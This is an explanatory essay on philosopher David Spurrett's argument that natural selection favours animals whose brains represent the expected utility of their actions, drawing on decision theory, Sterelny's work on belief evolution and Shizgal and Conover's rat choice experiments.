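# Why natural selection might favour agents that represent the expected utility of their actions

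## What does it mean for an agent to represent expected utility?

Expected utility measures how good an action is for an agent that is uncertain of the action's outcome. Economists use it to model shoppers and investors, and biologists use similar measures to model foraging animals. These models describe the agent's behaviour. A bird may divide its day between two feeding patches exactly as a utility calculation would recommend, but we could not conclude from this that anything in its brain represents the expected utility of going to either patch.

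The philosopher David Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, argues that natural selection will sometimes favour animals whose brains represent the expected utility of their actions. He expects this where the surroundings vary in ways that matter to the animal, where the animal can use its body in many ways, and where the gain in efficiency outweighs the resources the machinery uses.

### Expected utility

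Most actions have several possible outcomes. Write $p_i$ for the probability that action $a$ leads to outcome $o_i$, and $u(o_i)$ for the value of that outcome to the agent. The expected utility of the action is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its probability:

$$EU(a) = p_1u(o_1) + p_2u(o_2) + \dots + p_nu(o_n)$$

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example in which an agent chooses between £100 for sure and a lottery that pays £1,000 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The lottery pays £200 on average, twice the sure payment. But suppose that £0, £100 and £1,000 have utilities of 0, 1 and 4 for this agent, because extra money matters less to it the more it already has. Then the lottery has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The sure £100 has a utility of 1, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes the £100.

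Utilities have no natural unit. If we double all three numbers and add five, they become 5, 7 and 13. The lottery's expected utility is then 6.6, still below the sure payment's 7, so the choice is the same. For an animal, the relevant value might be the expected contribution to its fitness (its survival and reproduction), or something that predicts that contribution well enough.

### What a representation theorem shows

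In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which patterns of choice fit this formula. Their result is a representation theorem: a proof that an agent's ranking of lotteries meets certain conditions if and only if someone can assign utilities to the outcomes so that the agent always ranks the lottery with the higher expected utility higher. The conditions, or axioms, are these:

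- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent ranks one above the other or ranks them level.
- Transitivity: if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if A ranks above B and B above C, some chancy mixture of A and C ranks level with B.
- Independence: if A ranks at least as high as B, then a given chance of A (and otherwise C) ranks at least as high as the same chance of B (and otherwise C).
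- Reduction: a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries ranks level with the one-stage lottery that has the same final probabilities.

The way to find the utilities is simple enough to describe. Give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, look for the probability $p$ at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and having a lottery with chance $p$ of the best and $1-p$ of the worst. That $p$ is the outcome's utility. The agent in the example above would be indifferent between £100 and a 25% chance of £1,000, so on this scale £100 has a utility of 0.25. (It turned down the lottery because the chance was only 20%.)

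The observer who arrives at 0.25 has done nothing except watch choices. The same procedure would work on a pension fund, a pigeon or a machine with a fixed response to every offer, provided its choices met the axioms. So the theorem gives no information about what produces the choices. It does not follow that the theorem is empty, since some choices fail the test. A well-known case comes from Maurice Allais. Many people would take a 19% chance of £1,200 over a 20% chance of £1,000. Many of the same people would take £1,000 for sure over a gamble with an 80% chance of £1,000, a 19% chance of £1,200 and a 1% chance of nothing. Set the utility of £0 at zero. Taking the 19% chance of £1,200 requires

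$$0.19\,u(1200) > 0.20\,u(1000)$$

while taking the sure £1,000 requires $u(1000) > 0.80\,u(1000) + 0.19\,u(1200)$, which simplifies to

$$0.20\,u(1000) > 0.19\,u(1200).$$

No assignment of utilities to sums of money satisfies both. (One can sometimes restore the fit by describing the outcomes more finely, for instance by counting the frustration of missing a near-certain prize as part of the outcome.)

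Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but in 1954 Leonard Savage showed how to derive them from an agent's preferences. He considered an agent's ranking of acts whose results depend on an uncertain state of the world. If the ranking meets his longer list of axioms, one can derive from it both a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome. Here too, the probabilities and utilities describe the agent's choices. Spurrett cites Savage, and Frank Ramsey before him, for the long-standing idea that effective agents act *as if* they assign probabilities and maximise expected utility. An as-if maximiser is an agent whose choices fit the maximisation of some utility function, whatever happens inside it. Whether a rational agent ought to satisfy the axioms is a separate dispute.

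Some economists welcomed the lack of psychological commitment. In 1938, Paul Samuelson wanted a theory of consumer behaviour "freed from any vestigial traces of the utility concept". His work led to revealed preference theory, which treats a preference as a pattern in what people choose. Economists kept using the word "utility", but mostly without meaning to claim anything about people's minds.

### Behaviour, policies and internal values

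This requires a distinction between behaviour and mechanism, which the neuroscientist Anil Seth draws in *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*. He defines behaviour as the interaction between agent and surroundings that an observer sees, and mechanism as the structure on the agent's side that makes the interaction possible. One can be complicated while the other is simple. Herbert Simon's imaginary ant crosses a beach by following a single rule: if there is a clump of sand on the left, go right, and vice versa. Its path looks intricate because the beach is complicated.

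Konrad Lorenz's work on ducks offers a closer parallel to utility. Lorenz reasonably grouped a mother duck's activities with her young under the label "parenting behaviour", then found that quite different stimuli trigger the different activities. An observer sees that these stimuli all come from the duckling, but there is no reason to think that the mother combines them anywhere inside her. Likewise, an observer might correctly describe an animal as maximising some quantity even though no state inside the animal represents that quantity.

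A policy is intermediate between a pattern of behaviour and a set of internal values. In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents can learn from rewards, a policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state the agent may be in. It can be a lookup table or a mathematical function. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett compares a policy to a set of stimulus-response associations in behaviourist psychology. An action value, by contrast, is the expected total reward from taking a given action in a given state.

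Consider an invented animal at the edge of a pond, with three actions open to it and some made-up action values:

| State | Drink | Graze | Hide | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty, no predator | 6 | 2 | 0 | Drink |
| Hungry, no predator | 1 | 5 | 0 | Graze |
| Thirsty, predator in sight | −4 | −7 | 3 | Hide |

Erase the three columns of numbers, keep the last column, and the animal behaves in these situations exactly as before. Someone who only watched it at the pond could not tell which version they were watching. The numbers do contain more than the policy, however. They fix how much better one action is than another, and they fix what comes next if the best action is blocked. (Spurrett at times writes of a policy as itself ranking the available actions. Many policies do come from rankings, but a bare list with one action per state ranks nothing below the top, so it helps to keep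 the terms apart.)

An agent represents value explicitly when it has internal states that play the role of the number columns and affect what it does. A brain signal that rose and fell with the value of drinking but did not affect whether the animal drank would not qualify. Philosophers say that an agent "tokens" a value when it has such a state on a particular occasion. For example, the thirsty animal by the pond tokens a high value for drinking.

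An agent can represent expected utility without calculating it from the formula. Suppose an agent stores a single estimate of what the lottery yields, starting at 0, and after every play moves it a tenth of the way towards the utility it received. A win, worth 4, raises the estimate to 0.4, and a loss on the next play lowers it to 0.36. Over many plays the estimate fluctuates around 0.8, the lottery's expected utility, although the agent has stored neither the probability of winning nor the utility of the prize. This is a simplified relative of temporal-difference learning, which uses the gap between expected and actual reward to correct the estimate. The agent doesn't have to learn, either. Spurrett allows that evolution could in principle set the values in an animal that never revises them, though he does not know of a real animal like that.

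### Preferences as Spurrett defines them

Spurrett calls these internal states "preferences", which can mislead because decision theorists and ordinary speakers use the word for other things. In his sense, a preference is an internal state that represents the expected value of an action the agent could perform, or of a situation it can detect or anticipate. A system of preferences ranks the available actions given the state of the world and of the agent's body. For example, actions that lead to drinking move up the ranking when an animal is short of water, and defensive actions move up when it detects a predator.

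The signal that triggers an air-bag is not a preference under this definition. An accelerometer registers a sudden deceleration and the bag inflates. On a generous account of representation, the signal might count as representing a crash, but it does not encode how valuable inflating the bag would be, and nothing compares it with a signal in favour of doing something else. Spurrett does not insist on the word "representation". He adopts the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account of it without defending it, and he would accept talk of "tracking" values instead, as long as something in the agent does the tracking.

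Preferences in Spurrett's sense are sub-personal. They are part of the agent's workings, and the agent need not be aware of them or able to give them as reasons. He advises readers to think of rats and insects rather than people. These preferences can also be patchy. A creature might have a finely graded ranking of foods, yet switch between feeding and other activities without using any ranking. They can be inconsistent too, since the ordering may contain cycles or shift over time without good cause. Behaviour that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms is neither necessary nor sufficient for having preferences in this sense.

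Having such a preference requires much less than having a desire. On most philosophical accounts, desires belong to the whole person, are often conscious, and combine with beliefs to explain intentional actions. A strong desire for a snack sends a person to the pantry only if they believe there are cookies there. Such explanations involve a goal the person has in mind and a belief about how to reach it. A preference doesn't require a goal in this sense. A dehydrated animal can assign a high value to drinking without representing the state of being well hydrated or understanding how drinking brings it about. Natural selection may have shaped the animal's preferences to serve its survival, but the animal need not represent survival.

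### Environmental complexity and the evolution of belief

Spurrett's argument applies an older view about what minds are for, which Peter Godfrey-Smith developed in his 1996 book *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature*. The opening chapter, *Naturalism and teleology* (online edition 2012), names this view the environmental complexity thesis and states it most briefly: "The function of cognition is to enable the agent to deal with environmental complexity."

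"Function" here means the effect that explains why a thing is there, usually through natural selection. "Complexity" means variability, so a uniform environment is simple and one with many different states is complex. Only variation that makes a difference to the organism is relevant. If a cuckoo lays an egg in a reed-warbler's nest, the difference between that egg and the warbler's own matters a great deal to the warbler, but many other differences among the objects around it do not.

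Seth reports that Godfrey-Smith set two requirements for cognition to have a role. First, conditions that affect the organism's well-being, but which it may not be able to observe directly, must vary, because otherwise a fixed response would be enough. Second, those conditions must stand in stable relations to things the organism can observe, because otherwise its senses would give it no information about them. Seth adds that the thesis makes complexity necessary but not sufficient for cognition, so some organisms in a complex environment may well never evolve it. In *Complexity revisited*, Godfrey-Smith (2017) still finds value in the thesis, but considers it a mistake to have placed it firmly among theories that explain what is inside an organism by what is outside.

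Kim Sterelny used this framework in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) to explain how states resembling beliefs might have evolved from something much simpler. Spurrett (2015) discusses the account in detail in *The Natural History of Desire*. Sterelny starts with the detection system, which links one cue to one response. His example is the cockroach, which runs when its hair cells register a gust of air. The link is useful because enough of those gusts come from toads striking at the cockroach or people trying to swat it. Real animals may not have detection systems this pure, but the idealisation is the lowest level in Sterelny's account, which Christensen, in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, describes as a series of increasingly complex grades of representation.

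A detection system takes few resources to build and run, and it works well in what Sterelny calls a transparent environment, where simple cues reliably indicate what matters. Many environments are instead translucent, where the things that matter map onto the available cues in complex ways and no single cue is enough to identify them. Sometimes other organisms make cues unreliable because they benefit from doing so, and Sterelny calls these environments hostile. Some predators imitate the flashes that fireflies use to find mates, and eat the fireflies that approach. Certain beetles live off ants by mimicking the chemical signals that the ants use to tell nestmates from invaders.

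Where single cues fail, selection may favour what Sterelny calls robust tracking, in which the organism combines several cues before it responds. Reed-warblers deciding whether to reject an egg are sensitive to its size, colour and shape, to when it appeared, and to whether a cuckoo has recently been near the nest. Response breadth widens the range of possible responses, so an animal that has registered a predator might flee at once, approach it, or carry on with greater vigilance, perhaps depending on its own condition. Sterelny predicts that selection will favour response breadth, like every other step on the ladder, if the gains outweigh the costs and a suitable modification can evolve.

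An animal with both robust tracking and response breadth has what Sterelny calls decoupled representation. Many cues can contribute to the state that registers the predator, and that state can contribute to many different actions, so one can no longer identify it with a particular stimulus or with an instruction to do a particular thing. It tracks how the world is. This is why Sterelny calls such states belief-like, although they need not be conscious, and they fall well short of what a language-using human believes. The cockroach has nothing comparable. Its one internal signal does double duty, as a report that a predator is striking and as a command to run. (Ruth Millikan's name for states that combine the two jobs is "pushmi-pullyu representations".)

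Once the report no longer contains the command, something else has to determine which action the animal performs. The literature offers much less on this than on belief. Godfrey-Smith wrote that most of his 1996 book concerned belief-like rather than desire-like states. Sterelny gave belief three chapters and preference one, and he used much of that one to argue that his explanation of belief does not extend to preference, because he thought a built-in order of priorities among drives such as hunger and thirst would be enough for most animals. An animal that has correctly registered a predator still has to choose whether to run, approach or go on feeding, and Spurrett proposes an evolutionary explanation for this choice among actions.

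## How does a large behavioural repertoire create work for expected values?

Spurrett argues that preferences help an animal choose well. He states this as "Preferences enable efficient action selection" and calls it the efficiency rationale for preferences. To defend it, he has to show that choosing efficiently is often difficult and that preferences are a plausible way of dealing with the difficulty.

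He uses "action" broadly, for any useful activity of the muscles, glands and other parts that an animal can control from moment to moment, whether or not the animal intends anything by it. Keeping still can be an action. Action selection is whatever determines which of these parts become active and how strongly, and it need not involve any thinking. An animal selects its actions more efficiently the more they advance its goals and the fewer resources they use. The overall goal might be reproductive success, or a mixture of survival and reproduction.

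### What actions cost and what they bring in

An hour of grazing uses up an animal's energy, water and salt. It may also expose the animal to predators, and it takes time the animal could have spent on something else (economists call the value of the best forgone alternative the opportunity cost). The benefits of actions are just as varied. An action might bring food, water, rest, a mate, nest material or control of a nesting site.

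Some choices involve only one kind of return. An animal deciding whether to leave one feeding patch for another can compare how fast it expects to take in calories at each. But suppose it can either drink at a safe pond or eat at a dangerous site where it might also find a mate. The returns now differ in kind as well as amount, and all of them are uncertain.

Which option is better depends partly on the surroundings. There may be a predator near the watering hole, or no food close by but two patches of green in the distance. It also depends on how thirsty, hungry or tired the animal is. Sterelny thought that information about the animal's own state would be easy to get, because the parts of a body share interests and so would not send one another misleading signals. Spurrett finds this too optimistic, because any large body is home to other organisms, some of them hostile, and even the genes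 within one individual can have conflicting interests.

Honest signals can be hard to interpret too. Artificial sweeteners trigger receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugars. Salt receptors respond differently depending on how much sodium is already in the body, so the same signal can mean different things. No single receptor registers how warm a person is, and the receptors that contribute are unevenly spread. The nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, the cheeks have about four, and the lips have almost no cold receptors. These signals have to be combined before the person can sensibly seek more or less warmth. The temperature example is better evidence for the argument than the sweeteners, which are too recent to have influenced the evolution of the receptors they trigger.

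### Bodies whose parts have many uses

In *The Priority of Preferences*, Spurrett asks readers to imagine a medium-sized animal built like a Swiss Army knife, with a separate appendage for each thing a real pigeon or dog can do, such as drinking, putting food in its mouth or scratching its head. It is hard to see where all the appendages would go. If such an animal could exist, it would have to be much larger than a real animal with the same abilities, and it would carry many parts it hardly ever used.

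Animals use the same body parts for many jobs. An animal can use a jointed limb to walk, scratch, climb, hit and handle things. But some uses exclude others. A dog cannot walk and scratch at the same time, and an animal carrying something in its mouth cannot make some of its calls. So the animal needs some way to time switches between uses and to block attempts at two incompatible uses at once. Spurrett points out that this is an economic problem in the textbook sense, because it concerns how to allocate scarce means that have alternative uses.

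Parts of the body can also interfere with each other during a single action. The biceps and triceps pull the forearm in opposite directions, so it is easier to contract one if the other relaxes. Reaching on tiptoe for a high shelf requires many such combinations of contraction and relaxation at once, across several limbs. Parts that contribute nothing to an action may still have to avoid interfering with it. For example, a hand cannot pick a piece of fruit if the legs are carrying the body somewhere else. The opportunity cost of an action therefore includes whatever those parts could have been doing. The available actions also depend on posture, since an animal that is lying down generally can't jump.

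In 1906 the physiologist Charles Sherrington described how nervous systems deal with such conflicts. He argued that the pathways for competing reflexes converge before they reach the muscles, and that only one reflex gains control, rather than a blend. He called the place where they converge the final common path. It is the last point before the muscles where the nervous system can switch between two movements that cannot happen together.

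Where a conflict between two movements is settled depends on the movements. A simple inhibitory link can stop the biceps and triceps from working against each other, but tying a shoelace without falling over takes learning and co-ordination across much of the body. Spurrett's argument requires only that competing uses of the same muscles be settled somewhere before the muscles move. He does not assume that each final common path sits in one place or that there is only one for each conflict.

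An animal need not compare values to settle conflicts over its final common paths. Spurrett lists several other possibilities. The animal could have further reflexes arranged in a hard-wired hierarchy, or it could switch between broad modes such as resting, foraging and fleeing, each with its own pattern of using the body. A robot could use a table to look up which action wins. Final common paths are a convenient place for preferences to influence behaviour, but an animal can have these paths without having preferences.

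### Choosing among affordances

The psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, given the animal's body and needs. A chair affords sitting to a person of the right size. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave affordances a central role in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, his 2017 book on the evolution of minds, and described brains as control centres for dealing with them. Spurrett (2018), in *Affording Affordances*, replies that an account of what an animal could do does not settle which of those things it will do. He calls this the problem of affordance selection.

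The problem arises even when there is just one affordance. A key affords pecking to an experienced laboratory pigeon, but the pigeon does not peck it continually. Something has to determine when it pecks, how hard, and for how long, because pecking uses the pigeon's limited energy and time.

With more than one affordance, the animal may also have to give something up. An animal that is both hungry and thirsty may detect food on one side of its head and water on the other, but it has only one mouth. An animal that detects a predator while drinking can either carry on or flee. What makes two actions incompatible may be the layout of the world, the structure of the body, or both, and it can change. People once had to leave a queue to send an email. (Walking and chewing gum are compatible, but a researcher who wants exclusive options can count "walking and chewing", "walking and not chewing"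 and "chewing and not walking" as three separate behaviours.)

Gibson had part of an answer, because he thought animals directly perceive whether an affordance is good or bad for them. Spurrett accepts this as a start, but a theory must still explain how the perceived values lead to one action rather than another. He proposes that a system of preferences ranks the afforded actions by their costs and returns. The title of his paper plays on the other meaning of "afford", since preferences help an animal tell which of the available actions it has the resources for.

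Ruth Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe a fact and direct a response at once, can also conflict. In Spurrett's example, one calls for an animal to approach something while another calls for it to sit down and scratch an itch. A larger repertoire makes this worse, because each new command may conflict with every existing one. Five commands form 10 pairs, while fifty form 1,225. An animal could have a separate rule for each pair, but the rules would also have to allow for how thirsty, hungry or endangered it was. If each command instead had a value that rose and fell with the animal's condition, fifty values would be enough to settle every conflict.

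### The efficiency rationale and its qualifications

An animal may be able to meet one need through several actions, and one action may serve several needs. Each action uses many parts of the body, and each part contributes to many actions. To choose well, the animal must match its needs, opportunities and bodily capacities while all three are changing. Spurrett considers such many-to-many problems a paradigm case of complexity in the sense used in the environmental complexity thesis.

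Preferences that rank the animal's possible actions could solve the problem if they responded well enough to its condition and surroundings. Whatever controls its muscles could then favour actions near the top of the ranking. The ranking need not be perfect, and the animal need not always take the highest-ranked action. Spurrett counts it as an advantage if the animal does the better thing more often than it otherwise would.

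After considering objections, he replaces the one-line rationale with two more careful claims. First, in environments that are not transparent, preferences make action selection efficient for degrees of freedom that have alternative uses. Second, natural selection will favour preferences when their advantages outweigh their disadvantages and it can produce the necessary designs.

The phrase about alternative uses excludes parts that do only one job and can operate independently of every other control system. His example is a car air-bag, which can only inflate. No other system in the car uses it, so ranking inflation against other actions would be pointless. Few parts of an animal are quite like this, but a tear duct comes close.

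In a transparent environment, a set of simple links like the cockroach's might already be efficient, and preferences would have nothing to add.

The requirement that better choices recover more resources than the machinery uses rules out some animals, and measurement would have to show which ones. The last condition rules out useful designs that no series of viable modifications could produce. Spurrett suspects that the earliest preferences were elaborations of motor control systems, because dopamine modulates movement even in some animals that apparently cannot learn from reward, such as nematode worms. If so, the final common path evolved first, to co-ordinate the body, and evaluation was added to it later. His evidence for this sequence is thin, and he offers it only as an encouraging thought.

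The claim about selection is close to a truism, since natural selection tends to favour any heritable trait that can arise and that increases fitness on balance. The substantive parts of the rationale are the claim about efficiency and the conjecture that the gains have often outweighed the drawbacks.

### Which steps need a complex environment?

Conflicts over the use of muscles arise in any environment, because a limb cannot bend and straighten at once. The philosopher Fred Keijzer has argued that the first nervous systems evolved to co-ordinate contractile tissue, before external senses and environmental complexity mattered much. Spurrett amends Godfrey-Smith's thesis to allow for this, proposing that the function of cognition is to co-ordinate the agent's own capacities, which can include co-ordinating them with a complex environment.

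But expected values are of little use for co-ordination alone, because preferences help only when the best action varies. An animal whose whole life consisted of one swimming stroke would need its muscles to contract in the right order, but a fixed rhythm could achieve that.

The argument requires variation in what the animal should do, of a kind that simple cues do not settle. A complex environment is one source of such variation, and the animal's own changing needs are another. Suppose an animal with fifty possible actions lives in a tank where the food, the water and the temperature never change. It still gets thirsty when it has not drunk and tired when it has been active. If its needs followed a regular timetable, an internal clock could time its actions. If they did not, a thirst signal could trigger drinking and a hunger signal could trigger eating, and this would work until the animal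 was hungry and thirsty at once. Then the right action would depend on how hungry and how thirsty it was, although nothing outside it had changed. Spurrett allows for this when he remarks that preferences might serve no purpose in a transparent environment, "especially if the demands of internal environments are set aside".

The requirement that body parts have alternative uses is also narrower than the argument needs. The Swiss Army animal could drink and scratch itself at the same time, but it would still have one supply of energy and could be in only one place. If the pond were a mile from the pasture, the animal would still have to choose where to go, even with separate mouths for drinking and grazing. In *Affording Affordances*, Spurrett counts energy and time among the scarce means, alongside bodily degrees of freedom. This broader reading of the requirement fits his examples better.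 It also explains why the lone key poses a problem for the pigeon while the air-bag poses none for the car, since each peck uses energy and time that the pigeon needs for other things.

A large repertoire and a complex environment both make good choices harder and more valuable. Preferences are one way to make such choices, but neither condition guarantees that an animal will have preferences.

### Would representing values create a bottleneck?

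Some researchers in robotics object to internal representations in general. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that they are unnecessary, because the world can serve as "its own best representation". A robot can look at a wall to find out where it is. In 1997 the philosopher Andy Clark added the worry that processing representations creates a bottleneck, leading to delays or even paralysis. (Spurrett notes that many writers credit the phrase "representational bottleneck" to Brooks's paper, which does not contain it.) An animal that had to build a detailed model of its surroundings before acting might be too slow to escape a predator.

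Spurrett's main reply is that preferences do not represent the kind of fact Brooks had in mind. An animal can see where a pond is, but it can't see how much a drink is worth to it at that moment compared with running away, because that depends on its needs and on what it would lose by each action. Even if the body could "represent itself" as the world does, neither the body nor the world would automatically provide the return on an action.

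Preferences don't have to be elaborate, either. The objection about bottlenecks is strongest against agents that consult a rich model of the world between perceiving and acting. A preference can be as simple as a difference in activity among cells that already help to control a movement, and researchers have found something like this in the eye-movement circuits of monkeys. Rival actions converge on the same muscles whether or not the animal has preferences, because its limbs cannot do two incompatible things at once. Preferences use this existing bottleneck, so they need not add another.

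These replies refute the idea that preferences require a detailed world model, but they do less to show that preferences require few resources. An animal may need a good deal of processing to produce a single level of activity that reflects its thirst, the distance to the pond and the chance that a predator is waiting there. Spurrett concedes that producing and using preferences takes resources, and that for some animals the demand might be too great.

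Part of the delay might be avoidable if the brain did not have to consult a central register for every decision. Spurrett draws on the neuroscientist Paul Cisek's affordance competition hypothesis, according to which brains select and specify actions at the same time. Several partly specified actions compete while sensory information is still arriving, and one may begin before the brain has worked out all its details. Spurrett expects evaluation to be similarly spread around the brain, and partly duplicated. Attention, for example, would work faster with its own simplified copy of the animal's preferences. But the copies can conflict. An addict who has given up a drug may still find their attention drawn to things that predict it.

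### Could or must?

Other researchers have claimed more for internal values than Spurrett does. Shizgal and Conover (1996), in *On the neural computation of utility*, argue that an animal can choose in an orderly way only if the utilities of everything it is choosing among are "represented on a single, common dimension". The blog post *Shizgal and Conover’s ‘Orderly choice’ argument and evidence* (2013) restates this as an argument with two premises. The first is that orderly choice is possible, and the second is that it is possible only if a common dimension represents the utilities of all the competing resources. The conclusion is that a common dimension does represent them. The argument is valid, but it is still an open question whether the second premise is true and what "orderly" means in it.

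Shizgal and Conover let hungry rats choose between a squirt of sugar solution into the mouth and a train of electrical pulses to a part of the brain that rats will work to have stimulated. The rats chose by touching one of two empty spouts. A tube drained the swallowed sugar from the stomach so that the rats would not become full. The size of the sugar reward stayed the same, while the number of pulses varied from one two-minute trial to the next.

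When the trains had few pulses, the rat almost always took the sugar, and when they had many it took the stimulation. At moderate strengths, one rat gave up trains of 34 and 38 pulses when sugar was on offer, although it would work for the same trains when there was no sugar. A rat following the rule "take the stimulation whenever it is strong enough" would have chosen them both times. Shizgal and Conover concluded that the rat was comparing the two rewards on a common measure.

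They then tested whether rats could combine values. One spout now gave the sugar together with a train of 43 pulses, which the rat had liked about as much as the sugar, and the other gave stimulation alone. It took about 68 pulses to draw the rat away from the combination, compared with about 48 to draw it away from the sugar alone in the earlier experiment. So the rat valued the combination more than the sugar alone. Such orderly choices are good evidence of a common scale of value in the rat's behaviour.

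It is weaker evidence that a common scale must exist inside the rat, because a table listing the winner for every pair of offers would produce the same choices. Twenty strengths of stimulation combined with twenty amounts of sugar make 400 packages, so the table would need 79,800 entries, one for each possible pair. A rat that valued the two components separately and added the results would need only 40 values, and it could deal with packages it had never met. This makes an internal scale a much more plausible explanation for a small brain, but it doesn't rule out a table.

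The claim that a common currency is necessary can apply to the animal or to the biologist studying it. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, compares the claim about rats with one by the biologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston. They wrote that anyone who explains behaviour by its evolutionary advantage has to find a "common currency" for costs and benefits. A biologist can meet that requirement without supposing that the animal has one in its brain. Spurrett identifies three kinds of argument that the animal does have one: that it best explains orderly choices, that the convergence of control in the body makes it likely, and that neuroscientists have in effect observed it at work. He notes that researchers contest all three.

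For the efficiency rationale, Spurrett needs to claim only that preferences *could* make action selection more efficient. This claim is much easier to defend, and a single workable alternative does not refute it. But it also means that a difficult selection problem is not enough to show that an animal has preferences, because the animal might use something less demanding, such as Sterelny's built-in order of priorities.

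## Why one common scale and not a fixed order of priorities?

A fixed priority order is a built-in ranking of drives in which a higher drive overrides a lower one, whatever the amounts at stake. If safety ranks above thirst and thirst above hunger, the animal flees when it detects a threat, otherwise drinks if it is thirsty, and otherwise eats if it is hungry. It never has to compare the value of water with the value of food. Spurrett accepts that such an order can probably produce quick and adequate responses in a wide range of situations, but he objects that it ignores quantities. Simple economics gives an idea of how much an animal can lose by ignoring them.

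### Dividing a limited budget

Suppose an animal has $T$ hours to divide among several activities. Write $t_i$ for the hours it spends on activity $i$, and $f_i(t_i)$ for the benefit it gets from them. Assume for now that we can measure all the benefits on one scale and add them up. The animal then does best with the times that maximise

$$f_1(t_1) + f_2(t_2) + \dots + f_n(t_n), \quad \text{where } t_1 + t_2 + \dots + t_n = T.$$

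Now let the animal move a small amount of time, $\varepsilon$, from activity $j$ to activity $i$. It gains about $\varepsilon f_i'(t_i)$ and loses about $\varepsilon f_j'(t_j)$. Here $f_i'$ is the marginal return on activity $i$, the rate at which its benefit grows with extra time. The move pays if $f_i'(t_i)$ is larger than $f_j'(t_j)$, and the opposite move pays if it is smaller. In the best division no move pays, so all the activities that receive any time must have the same marginal return:

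$$f_1'(t_1) = f_2'(t_2) = \dots = f_n'(t_n) = \lambda$$

Economists call $\lambda$ the shadow price of the budget. It is the rate at which the total benefit would grow if the animal had slightly more time. The animal should spend more time on an activity only if the extra time would add benefit at a higher rate than this.

For example, suppose an animal has ten hours to divide between feeding and drinking, and that $t$ hours of feeding bring a benefit of $12\sqrt{t}$ while $t$ hours of drinking bring $6\sqrt{t}$. The marginal returns are $6/\sqrt{t}$ for feeding and $3/\sqrt{t}$ for drinking. They are equal when feeding gets four times as long as drinking, so the best split is 8 hours of feeding and 2 of drinking. The total benefit is then $12\sqrt{8} + 6\sqrt{2}$, or about 42.4, and the shadow price is about 2.1 per hour. An even split yields only 40.2, because after five hours of each,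 a little more feeding would bring twice the benefit of a little more drinking.

An animal that put feeding strictly first would keep feeding as long as it got any benefit from it. In this example, it would feed for all ten hours and get 37.9. If it put drinking strictly first, it would get 19.0. Both orders do worse than splitting the time evenly, which the animal could do without knowing the returns.

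The rule picks out the best division only if returns diminish, as they do here. If an activity brought in more per hour the longer the animal kept at it, the animal might do better to specialise. An activity whose first minutes return less than the shadow price should get no time. If the benefits interact, for instance because food is of little use without water, we have to express the total benefit as a single function of the times spent on all the activities, but the marginal returns must still be equal.

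The rule also describes the best division without specifying how an animal might find it. An internal clock set to 8 hours and 2 would work as long as the returns stayed the same. If the benefit of drinking doubled to $12\sqrt{t}$ in a hot spell, the best split would become 5 hours and 5, with a total of 53.7, but the animal with the clock would get 50.9. An animal that could compare the two marginal returns could find the new split by switching whenever the other activity offered a higher one.

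### Why the scale cannot be calories

Many models of foraging measure success by an animal's net rate of calorie intake, but Spurrett argues that calories cannot replace something as abstract as utility as the common scale, because no single good is always in shortest supply. Sometimes calories limit what an animal can do, but at other times the limit is water, a particular nutrient or time. He compares this to buying groceries, where people who are not poor are more likely to run short of time than of money.

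An animal that ranked its actions by calories alone would have no reason to drink plain water. Counting a unit of water as worth, say, one and a half units of energy would fix this, but the scale would then no longer measure calories, just as a price in grams of gold does not measure how much gold is in a loaf. The exchange rate would also have to change as the animal became thirstier. Spurrett concludes that preferences must be expressed in a quantity more abstract than any of the goods they compare.

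It is hard to say what this quantity should be for a whole animal. Spurrett cites a 1975 paper by David McFarland and Richard Sibly on the difficulty of constructing an idealised "command space", which would represent what an animal's changing needs imply for its behaviour. Biologists who study animals from the outside face a similar difficulty, because the common currency that McNamara and Houston called for in 1986 has to cover food, water and the risk of death together. The obvious candidate is expected fitness, but an animal cannot sense that directly, so its internal scale could at best use things that predict it.

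### The case for a built-in order of drives

Sterelny thought that most animals could manage without a common scale. He started from the view that the parts of a body gain nothing by misleading one another, and he expected selection to improve the signals they send. When the body departs from its normal state, this has physical side effects that other parts of the body can detect. Over time, selection should make these effects less noisy and the systems that monitor them more efficient. He asked what an animal would gain by also having preferences about drinks if thirst already indicates reliably that it needs water.

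Two drives can still prompt incompatible actions at the same time, and Sterelny appealed to the built-in order to resolve such conflicts. He did not describe this order in detail, but he referred with approval to the robots of Rodney Brooks. Brooks built control systems in layers, each of which links sensors to motors for one task, such as avoiding obstacles or exploring. Under certain conditions, one layer overrides another. Brooks called this design a subsumption architecture. It can resolve conflicts without any layer representing how valuable its task is.

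Sea slugs have a similar arrangement. Spurrett cites work from 1977 by Davis and colleagues on slugs that eat almost anything. These slugs release a hormone during egg-laying that inhibits eating, and without it they would eat the eggs they had just laid. The slug does not have to represent eating its eggs as a bad idea, because laying them suppresses eating. This solution needs few resources, and it suits the problem because the better action hardly varies. A meal is presumably seldom worth a clutch of eggs, however hungry the slug is.

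### What reliable signals leave undecided

Receptors such as those for salt and temperature give ambiguous readings. Spurrett also points out that a bodily need may involve several organs, which differ in how fast they signal and how fast they respond to what the animal does. More receptors might make the signals more accurate, but they would use energy and give the brain more to process. So an animal's body can be translucent in Sterelny's own sense, even if no part of it is hostile to the rest.

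His other reply is more important, because it works even if Sterelny is right about the signals. An animal could have a perfect gauge for every need and still not know what to do, because most needs can be met in several ways. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. A dehydrated animal can drink or eat, since almost all food contains some water. Each option has its own drawbacks, some much worse than others. An animal can survive a good deal of mild hunger, but a single attack can kill it. Spurrett points out that chess players can see the whole board and still find it hard to choose a move.

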